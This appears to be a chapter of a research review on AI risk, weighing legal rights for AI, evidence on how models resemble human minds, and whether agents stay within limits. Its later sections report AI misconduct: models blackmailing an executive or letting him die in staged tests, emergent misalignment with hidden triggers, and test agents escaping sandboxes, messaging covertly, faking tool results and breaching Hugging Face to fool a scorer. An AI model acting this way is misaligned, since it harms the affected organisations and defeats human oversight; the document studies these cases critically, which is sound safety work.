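Salib and Goldstein have evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review that they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade between countries with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before 1914 and still went to war. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case in which a country attacked because it feared a rival was becoming too strong. If AI systems improved quickly, both sides would have that fear.

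They also point out that foreign companies and immigrants can enforce contracts in countries where they can't vote. Governments rarely tax them so heavily that these rights become worthless, since everyone would then lose the benefits of doing business with them. The comparison fits Hanson's retired humans less well, because they would mostly be spending their savings rather than producing anything.

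The stronger side doesn't always protect an arrangement it profits from. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition targeted rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to do business in Portugal because they couldn't collect a debt from someone the Inquisition had imprisoned. The Inquisition ruined the merchants it targeted even though doing so badly damaged Portugal's own trade.

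A more serious problem for Hanson is that law can protect the strong from one another without protecting the weak. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed some 800 English monasteries, nunneries and friaries and took their land, much of it legally held for centuries. Other landowners didn't conclude that their own estates were next, and many bought the monks' land. The Cherokee had a written constitution and won a case against Georgia in the US Supreme Court in 1832, but the army still forced most of them from their land six years later, and thousands died. American property law continued to protect the settlers. AI systems could likewise exclude humans from the law's protection, since they could tell humans from machines at least as easily as the settlers could tell who was Cherokee.

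(Most of the English monks did get pensions, so their case isn't entirely discouraging for would-be retirees.)

A shared law would protect people better if excluding them from it were difficult or would harm the AI systems' own interests. For example, AI systems might own shares in the same companies as people and rely on the same land registers and courts. Some might also care about human welfare and take our side. But none of this would happen automatically, and it would protect people much less if AI systems ran the courts and the police, as they might after a gradual disempowerment of humans.

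Salib and Goldstein therefore try to stop AI systems from becoming overwhelmingly strong. An AI system would lose its rights if it improved itself without human oversight or bought weapons or political influence. It would have to tell regulators how it used its computing power and would have no right to privacy or to copy itself freely. They also suggest a device that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI systems attacked. Losing those chips would hurt AI systems far more than people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary chips.

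These rules would need people who could detect and punish violations, so the proposal still relies on human control. It gives AI systems an incentive to accept that control while people can still exercise it. Its proponents admit that "we are dead either way" if an AI system is powerful enough to win easily, so rights would make no difference in that case.

Rights could also make matters worse. An AI system with moderate power could trade peacefully for years, use the profits to become overwhelmingly strong and then attack. Salib and Goldstein think the risk is worth taking because, in their model, conflict is almost certain without rights. That holds only if people couldn't control such a system in some other way. If they could, war would be unlikely even without rights, and giving the system property would make it more powerful.

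They would rather grant rights too early than too late, partly because nobody will know exactly when the first dangerous systems will arrive. But mistakes would be hard to correct. A government that withdrew the rights would confirm the fears the rights were meant to calm, and by then the AI systems would have lawyers and money, as well as human business partners who wanted them to keep both.

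## How far present AI systems resemble human minds

Much of the evidence that trade could keep AI systems peaceful comes from human groups, such as the Hindus and Muslims of India's trading cities. This evidence applies to AI systems only as far as they resemble people, and a premise of the argument from unfamiliar goals is that they don't. Researchers have started to measure how closely real models resemble people.

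An AI system could resemble people in its behavior, its inner workings or its values. Resembling them in one of these ways doesn't guarantee resembling them in the others. A calculator, for example, gets the same answers as an accountant by a different method.

### Predicting what people choose

In a typical psychology experiment on choice, a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the winnings which one pays better. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) turned 160 experiments into text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, further on this text and called the result Centaur.

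The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. It assigned an average probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. (These are geometric means, converted from the log-likelihoods in the paper.) Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it also predicted choices in kinds of experiment missing from its training, such as a test of logical reasoning. In some simple economic games, it predicted human players' moves correctly 64% of the time but a computer program's moves only 35% of the time. People given the same task had also found the program harder to predict.

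Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to imitate people, so its success doesn't show that ordinary AI assistants behave like people. For example, people often try the slot machine they know less about to learn more, but many language models don't. I find it more telling that Llama, without special training, came close to models that psychologists had designed for these experiments. Human writing must therefore contain a lot of information about how humans choose.

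Good predictions reveal little about how a system works. Babylonian astronomers could predict lunar eclipses without knowing that the Earth goes round the Sun. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether Centaur's match with human behaviour is a sign that it shares the mechanisms of human thought.

### Brain scans and a shared workspace

Brain scans provide more direct evidence about inner workings. In *Centaur*, an earlier version of the study, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices, and tried to predict the activity in each brain region from the activity inside the model. Centaur's activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did, although Centaur had not been trained on brain data. The researchers ran a similar comparison with scans of five people who each read 1,000 short sentences.

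This suggests that the model and the brain hold some of the same information, such as how much reward the last choice brought, but two systems can share information without working the same way.

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a likeness in how a model organises its thinking. They started from global workspace theory, which says that the brain does most of its work in separate unconscious processes, and that we become conscious of the small part that it shares with all of them. We can usually put that part into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they therefore searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for patterns of activity that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer ℓ of the network they calculated

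J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ]

Here h_ℓ is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, which determines the next word. The fraction measures how much a small change in h_ℓ would alter h_final. E averages this over a thousand texts to pick out what the model could say in general, not just what it is about to say in one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

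When researchers asked a language model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a pattern for "spider" appeared inside the model, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered six instead of eight. In another test, they showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo. But it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish.

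According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Removing the J-space's most active contents left the model able to speak fluently and recall simple facts, but reduced its ability to reason in several steps almost to zero. People also speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, but need conscious effort for a long calculation.

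Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, call the discovery a landmark in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They have some stake in the discovery because it supports their theory, but they also describe large differences between the model and the brain. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas information passes through a language model's layers only once for each token. The model has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. They first thought its workspace held much more than ours, because it can hold about 25 concepts and human working memory usually holds three or four items. Further analysis suggested that the 25 concepts amount to about six separate ideas.

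One model does seem to share a broad feature of human thinking, a workspace, though nobody designed it to. This is good evidence against the idea that a mind with such different hardware must be unlike ours in every way. But a workspace can serve any goal, including a murderer's.

### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic researchers traced how a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds numbers (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Schoolchildren add 36 and 59 by adding the 6 and the 9, writing down 5 and carrying 1. The model instead uses parallel routes, including one that estimates the size of the answer and another that works out its last digit. If the first puts the answer between 88 and 97 and the second gives a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95.

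Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found an odder method in three other models, which represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and seem to add by rotating it. Rotation can add numbers the way a clock hand adds hours. On a clock face with ten hours, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 stops at 5, the last digit of 15.

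When someone asks Claude how it added two numbers, it describes carrying the 1. This account is wrong, though Claude isn't lying. ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks* explains that the model learned to describe arithmetic from human writing but developed its own way of doing it, which it can't access when describing what it did.

This is clear evidence that the model works differently from a human mind, but its false account is rather human. Dehaene and Naccache compare it with choice blindness, shown in experiments where people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces and a researcher secretly hands them the other photograph. Many of them then explain why they preferred the face they hadn't chosen. We therefore can't rely on a model's own account of why it acted, just as we can't always rely on a person's.

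### A liking for cats

Some models can also pick up traits in a way that no person does. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although nothing in the numbers referred to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) quotes one student's answer to a question about its favourite animal: "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

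A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model generally picked up the teacher's preferences only when both started from the same base model. A likely reason is that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights, and training on them can shift similar weights in the same direction but doesn't have this effect on a model with different weights. People wouldn't pick up a stranger's preferences by reading numbers the stranger had chosen.

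*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that reduces the computing resources needed for training by freezing a model's weights and adjusting a small set of extra ones. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains models for outside customers, so it is hard to tell how far LoRA explains those results. If the paper is right, subliminal learning is weaker evidence about AI systems in general. It would still matter in practice, because LoRA is popular and developers often train one model on another's output. A bad trait could spread this way even if someone checked the output for signs of it, because the output might contain only numbers.

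### Characters from human writing

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why AI assistants often seem human. A model first learns to predict human writing. To predict what a character in a story will say next, it has to represent what that character believes and wants, so it learns to simulate a huge range of characters. Further training then picks out and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. On this account, a person chatting with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

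This would explain some strange mistakes. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. A Claude model that ran a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and red tie. There is also evidence from inside the models. Researchers found a pattern of activity that tracks how much a model is acting as an assistant. That pattern existed before assistant training, when it seemed to represent helpful human characters.

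Other mistakes are hard to imagine a person making. Models that are good at advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said no, then yes, and apologised for the confusion. Marks and colleagues compare the model in these cases to an author who doesn't know enough to write a clever character convincingly. The comparison is plausible, but it makes their account hard to test, because they can count humanlike behaviour as support and attribute inhuman behaviour to the model's lack of skill.

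One of their own experiments fits their view less well. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin. Heads meant that the assistant would get a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant that it would have to help poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, and a neutral author would have made the two results equally likely. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across fifty versions of the test, the same model before assistant training was usually close to even. So the assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. The preference was a good one, but the result suggests that understanding the assistant character may not be enough to predict the whole system.

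Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete their account is. The possibilities range from a model that has no goals of its own and runs the character as a computer runs a program, to an alien creature that wears the character as a mask and could take it off.

### Emergent misalignment

The most disputed evidence about values comes from an experiment that Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* the following January. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and not tell the user about them. The model then behaved badly in ways unrelated to code, which they call emergent misalignment (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). It sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity, and it gave some users violent advice. On a selected set of unrelated questions,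 about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model (Nature Asia, *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, 2026).

The reason for writing the insecure code made a large difference. *Emergent Misalignment*, the original report, changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model no longer became misaligned. The paper also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared. The model was misaligned only then, so anyone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have missed the problem.

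Marks and colleagues think their account explains all this. A programmer who secretly sabotages a customer's work is probably malicious, so the training makes the assistant more like a malicious character in general, whereas someone who writes the same code for a class is being helpful. Other researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls the misaligned behaviour and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the change varies a lot between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

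People who fear AI see a warning in these results. A small change to a model's training had large effects that its makers didn't intend, and those effects could stay hidden unless a trigger was present. A developer might cause similar effects by accident, for instance by rewarding a model for code that passes a flawed test. Betley and colleagues conclude that the field needs a mature science that can predict such effects.

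Optimists can point out that the model turned into a familiar villain rather than acquiring some incomprehensible goal, and that a sentence about a security class was enough to prevent this. If one kind of bad behaviour brings others with it, one kind of good behaviour might bring other good behaviour, so developers may not have to teach a model every human value separately. Even Yudkowsky said at the time that this was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because good traits seemed to be getting tangled up together.

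I think both sides are partly right. The experiment is evidence that models group values roughly as people do, which makes it less likely that training will produce a random goal. But it doesn't show that a model will end up with the good group of values. If a model's virtues depend on one another, training that damages one may damage the rest.

### Preferences that nobody chose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried to measure models' values more directly. They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and checked whether the answers fitted a single consistent ranking. More capable models' answers fitted better. The answers also showed some preferences no developer would have wanted, such as valuing the AI system itself above some people.

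But forcing a model to choose can make it appear to have a preference when it has none. Someone who thinks two charities are equally good but must keep choosing between them may always pick the more familiar name. Over thousands of questions, that habit would look like a value. A model's answers about imaginary choices may also differ from its actions, as people's do. The results are a good reason to test what models do in realistic situations, but weak evidence that they would sacrifice anyone.

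### Erratic and consistent errors

A ranking of preferences is dangerous only if the system acts on it consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether more capable models fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. Suppose a self-driving car should stop at a line, but it stops 1 metre past it half the time and 5 metres past it the other half. On average it stops 3 metres past the line, so bias² is 9. Each stop is 2 metres from that average, so the variance is 4 and the total error is 13. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, which here is 4/13, or 31%. A car that always stopped 3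 metres past the line would have an incoherence of zero.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Question difficulty can't be the only cause, because longer answers to the same science question were more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were right about equally often.

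The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards a target. As these networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Added size seemed to improve their grasp of the target faster than their consistency in pursuing it.

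Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This would resemble human behaviour, since people in a survey they include judged more intelligent humans, animals and organisations to be less coherent. Their finding is evidence against the assumption that greater intelligence automatically brings single-mindedness. It seems to conflict with *Utility Engineering*, but a model could easily answer short questions consistently and still act incoherently in a long task.

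A high incoherence score offers limited reassurance, because it measures only the share of error that comes from variance. If an improved system cut bias² from 9 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, its incoherence would rise from 31% to 67%, even though it would be safer and more consistent, with total error down from 13 to 3. Erratic errors are also easier to remove than systematic ones. Averaging ten independent attempts would cut a variance of 4 to 0.4 but leave a bias² of 9 unchanged, so a large population of copies that checked one another's work might fail much more coherently than a single copy. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the averaging effect on science questions, but they point out that an agent often can't undo an action and try again.

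Their tasks also had clear right answers, and they believe the training goals matched what people wanted. They expect consistent errors to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing, the case that worries Russell most. The models they tested date from 2025, so the pattern may be different in today's far more capable ones.

### More reinforcement learning

Most of the argument that AI systems resemble human minds depends on their training on human writing, but developers increasingly train them by rewarding success. Rewards alone can produce great skill without human examples. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves.

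Today's assistants first learn from human writing. Marks and colleagues expect later training to reuse the characters learned there because that is simpler than building new goals, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. Later training may also mostly draw out abilities a model already has rather than teach new ones. Marks and colleagues expect it to teach more as training with rewards grows, but they are less sure whether models will stop reusing human characters. Earlier studies give mixed evidence on how much models learn at this later stage. In one, models struggled to learn unfamiliar secret codes, but in another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

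Marks and colleagues say their account didn't seem to become less useful during 2025, when developers greatly expanded this kind of training. They know Claude well, but this is an impression, not a measurement. There were also signs to the contrary. That year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published private reasoning in which OpenAI's o3 used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "vantage" in ways no human writer would.

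They think a model would be most likely to lose its human character in work that no human does, such as reading raw data from industrial sensors or running hundreds of factories at once. If so, some of the systems with the most power over the physical world would be the first to become less humanlike.

### Whether likeness would be reassuring

Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in AI systems to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. Such behaviour would be no less harmful, but it would be easier to find, because researchers would know what to look for and could compare it with many human examples.

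Minds with a human character can use power in very different ways. George Washington gave up command of his army in 1783 and went home to his farm, while Napoleon made himself emperor in 1804 and fought most of Europe. A model trained on human writing has learned to imitate both, and we need to know which one it would resemble if no one could stop or punish it.

Even decent people may depend on their circumstances to stay decent. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey him, has to sleep, and eventually dies. Most of us also need our neighbours' help and fear their disapproval. An AI system with the character of a fairly good person, but with a million copies and no need for anyone else, would be in a position no person has ever been in.

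The way humans treat less capable creatures is also discouraging. Most people dislike cruelty to animals, yet we kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year, many after short lives in cramped sheds. Few of the people who eat them wish them any harm. We would have good reason to fear an AI system that closely resembled us in its attitude to less capable beings.

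## Whether capable AI systems stay within the limits set for them

Researchers can't safely test how an AI system would use power over humanity, but they can observe what agents do when a much smaller limit, such as a rule against using other people's passwords, blocks a goal. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes staged tests and real break-ins.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, tested 16 models from several companies. In the main experiment, each model played Alex, an agent that read and sent email at a fictional company and had instructions to serve American interests. Alex learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and that an executive, Kyle, would replace it that day with a system with different goals. It also learned that Kyle was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed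 Kyle in 96 of 100 attempts. The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1, 15% for GPT-4o and zero for Llama 4 Maverick.

Anthropic then dropped the instruction about American interests and told the models that the replacement would have the same goals. GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing Kyle, but Claude Opus 4 still did it 86% of the time. In another scenario, the models faced no threat of replacement, but a rival company that shared their goal asked for secret blueprints. Every model leaked them at least occasionally. In the most extreme scenario, Kyle was trapped in a server room where he would soon die, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models whose results Anthropic reported canceled it more than half the time.

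The scenarios were contrived, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its researchers kept adjusting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They made the rest of the board unreachable and implied that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him, so that blackmail looked like the only way out. Models are also trained on a lot of fiction, in which an affair discovered an hour before a deadline usually matters to the plot. None of the models blackmailed anyone when they faced neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Anthropic also knew of no such behaviour in real use at the time.

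If the models were playing along with a story, we would expect them to behave worse when they thought the situation was fictional. In 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide before acting whether it was in a test. The model said the situation was real in about 107 runs and blackmailed Kyle in 59 of those. It said it was in a test in about 324 runs and blackmailed him in only 21 of those. This is some evidence against the idea that it was playing along, though a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong. It also suggests that tests may make models look better behaved than they are.

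Direct orders reduced blackmail but did not eliminate it. When the instructions told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. The story may have been artificial, but the order the model disobeyed was clear.

### Agents that weren't supposed to meet

Real agents broke more serious limits in July 2026, when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must exploit a known weakness in a program to obtain a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It ran the agents in sandboxes, which are environments meant to isolate them from the internet and each other.

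In a technical report that August, OpenAI traced the behaviour back to training in May. An agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get online through Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software, and happened to leave a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file for its task used Artifactory to leave a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and wrote their own. By the end of the month, they were using information from this improvised message board to reach the internet.

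People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times. One team saw agents using the board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call said the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed, and investigators found that the agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers handling incidents still hadn't understood that agents were communicating or why it mattered.

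The agents had a new board the next day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the records and found that an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 had concluded that its task was impossible because the target program threw away the output it needed. The agent noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory and that other agents could read their names, so it created one whose name was a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

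The agents quickly became organised. PHASEONE10841 passed its notes to an agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and that agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others set up mailboxes and rules for vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. But one agent announced a risky plan, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody answered.

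### Fooling a scorer that didn't exist

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have got full marks just by submitting it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check how they got the flag and reject it if they had cheated. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool such a scorer, although OpenAI wasn't using one.

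The agents tried to swap their targets for easier ones, fake the records of their actions and tamper with the scoring. They also treated Hugging Face as a possible source of records of other ExploitGym attempts, which might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens that users had exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose private information.

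That afternoon another agent got a server to run its commands, and the attack grew rapidly. About 700 agents took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 active on the board during this period. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers.

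The attack faded early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI didn't realise until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. It found out only because agents were by then attacking OpenAI's systems, some using keys that earlier agents had left behind.

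### What the agents wanted

In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the models had been looking for answers to help them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

Wijk and colleagues reached a somewhat different conclusion. They examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or passwords. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. These motives are hard to separate because an agent might want another agent's record either to copy the answer or to see how the scorer had graded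 it.

These figures may be inaccurate, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. The rest ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

Both motives are as familiar as those of a student who steals the mark scheme. Nobody has found evidence that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face or gain power for its own sake, so the incident gives little support to the idea that training produces bizarre final goals. But it does support Russell's point about the coffee robot, because the goal of passing a test was enough to give the agents a reason to break into a company.

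These agents behaved only partly as instrumental convergence predicts. Many gathered resources, often without a clear idea of how the resources would help. The theory also predicts that agents will try to keep running, but some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs. One coordinator told a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer agreed. Many of these agents thought they had already failed, so they had little to lose. Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to take the risk.

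The agents seemed to care about each other and called one another peers. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread to unofficial channels. Loyalty to colleagues is a very human trait, but nobody had meant the agents to be loyal in this way, and it made them harder to control. They also had the open channel and repeated dealings that Drexler warned would make collusion easier.

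The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." But one agent refused to take part because it thought the activity was malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, though it kept using its stolen access. When an agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked account, the agent that had found the access tokens vetoed the idea as social engineering.

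Wijk and colleagues found that at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one. They found little sign of agents trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks. But about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results. These were small, obvious tests meant for the imaginary scorer, but an agent could use the same technique to mislead a human reader.

### What training had rewarded

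OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It used a flaw to access the original, copied it and received the reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the website had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights and changed the time. Such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised messages between agents didn't become much more common overall, but the more serious ones increased sharply.

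These rewards directly taught agents to break limits, whereas the reward in the coin experiment only left open which goal the agent would learn. Nobody noticed the problem in time. The direct link to rewards is encouraging in one respect, because developers know how to stop rewarding a behavior once they have found it. But OpenAI says its training runs are so large that it is difficult to make sure every task can be solved in the intended way.

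Impossible tasks seem to have been especially important. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Anthropic saw something similar in its staged tests, where models preferred ethical methods when these could achieve their goals. Present models seem to break limits mainly when the permitted route fails. This is reassuring about routine work, but less so about the very hard problems people most want superhuman AI to solve.

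### Faulty tests and disobedience

Human mistakes contributed to several of these incidents, but a faulty test is a different problem from a disobedient agent. If a tester accidentally gives an agent the address of a real company and tells it to break in, an agent that does so is following orders. An agent that breaks in knowing the company is off limits is disobeying, even if the tester left a way out of the sandbox.

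The Hugging Face incident involved both problems. OpenAI set impossible tasks, relied on software with undiscovered flaws and let the tests resume after several warnings. But each agent was clearly told to use only one particular weakness, and the agents put enormous effort into getting around that rule. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

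Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. The tests were misconfigured, so the breaches are weaker evidence of disobedience, but they are no less worrying for the organisations.

Other cases are harder to classify because the public knows little about the agents' instructions. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes two from the summer. In one, OpenAI agents took public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. In the other, agents found keys for accessing government data at the Department of Education but gathered only public information. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack one of the department's websites. OpenAI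 hasn't confirmed this. According to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*, Australia's prime minister said an OpenAI agent had got into the government's national health system without compromising sensitive information.

### Pausing and starting again

OpenAI has responded more than once by pausing some of its work. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training and expanded its monitoring of its most capable models. It estimates that this monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the models, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. That is a lot of computing power, but probably worth using if it prevents another incident like July's.

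In September a research model took advantage of a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, although OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

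OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out a route that is harder to exploit.

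It's better for agents to find such flaws during an exercise than during an attack. But in a separate review, METR and Redwood found more weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the patches.

In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. Giving up a product costs a company money, so this is better evidence of caution than a promise, even though GPT-6.2 Astra soon followed.

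### How reassuring the limited damage is

The attack on Hugging Face could have been much worse. It didn't affect OpenAI's customer data, and the agents obtained only limited internal data from Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, then found another version four days later and shut it down. Some of the last agents on the board noticed that their stolen access no longer worked, and they either waited or told the others instead of behaving like agents fighting for control of the world.

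But OpenAI can't take much credit for limiting the damage. Most of the attackers had stopped, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest, a week before OpenAI realised its agents were involved. The agents were also looking for information rather than trying to cause harm. If they had tried to wipe the servers, they might have succeeded long before anyone at OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI argues that its normal safeguards would have prevented much of this. After the incident, it created a test of how often agents break into infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym tasks. With the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products, the rate of break-ins could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

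If these results hold up, fairly simple precautions can make a large difference. But the results come from OpenAI itself, which calls some of them preliminary and designed the new test after learning what had gone wrong. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough if a company runs millions of agents.

AI may be able to help fix the failures of AI systems. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. This supports Pope and Belrose's hope that each generation of AI can help people control the next. But it shows only that AI can reduce failures somebody has already identified. Before May, few people at OpenAI would have thought to list agents leaving each other notes in the software store as a failure to fix.

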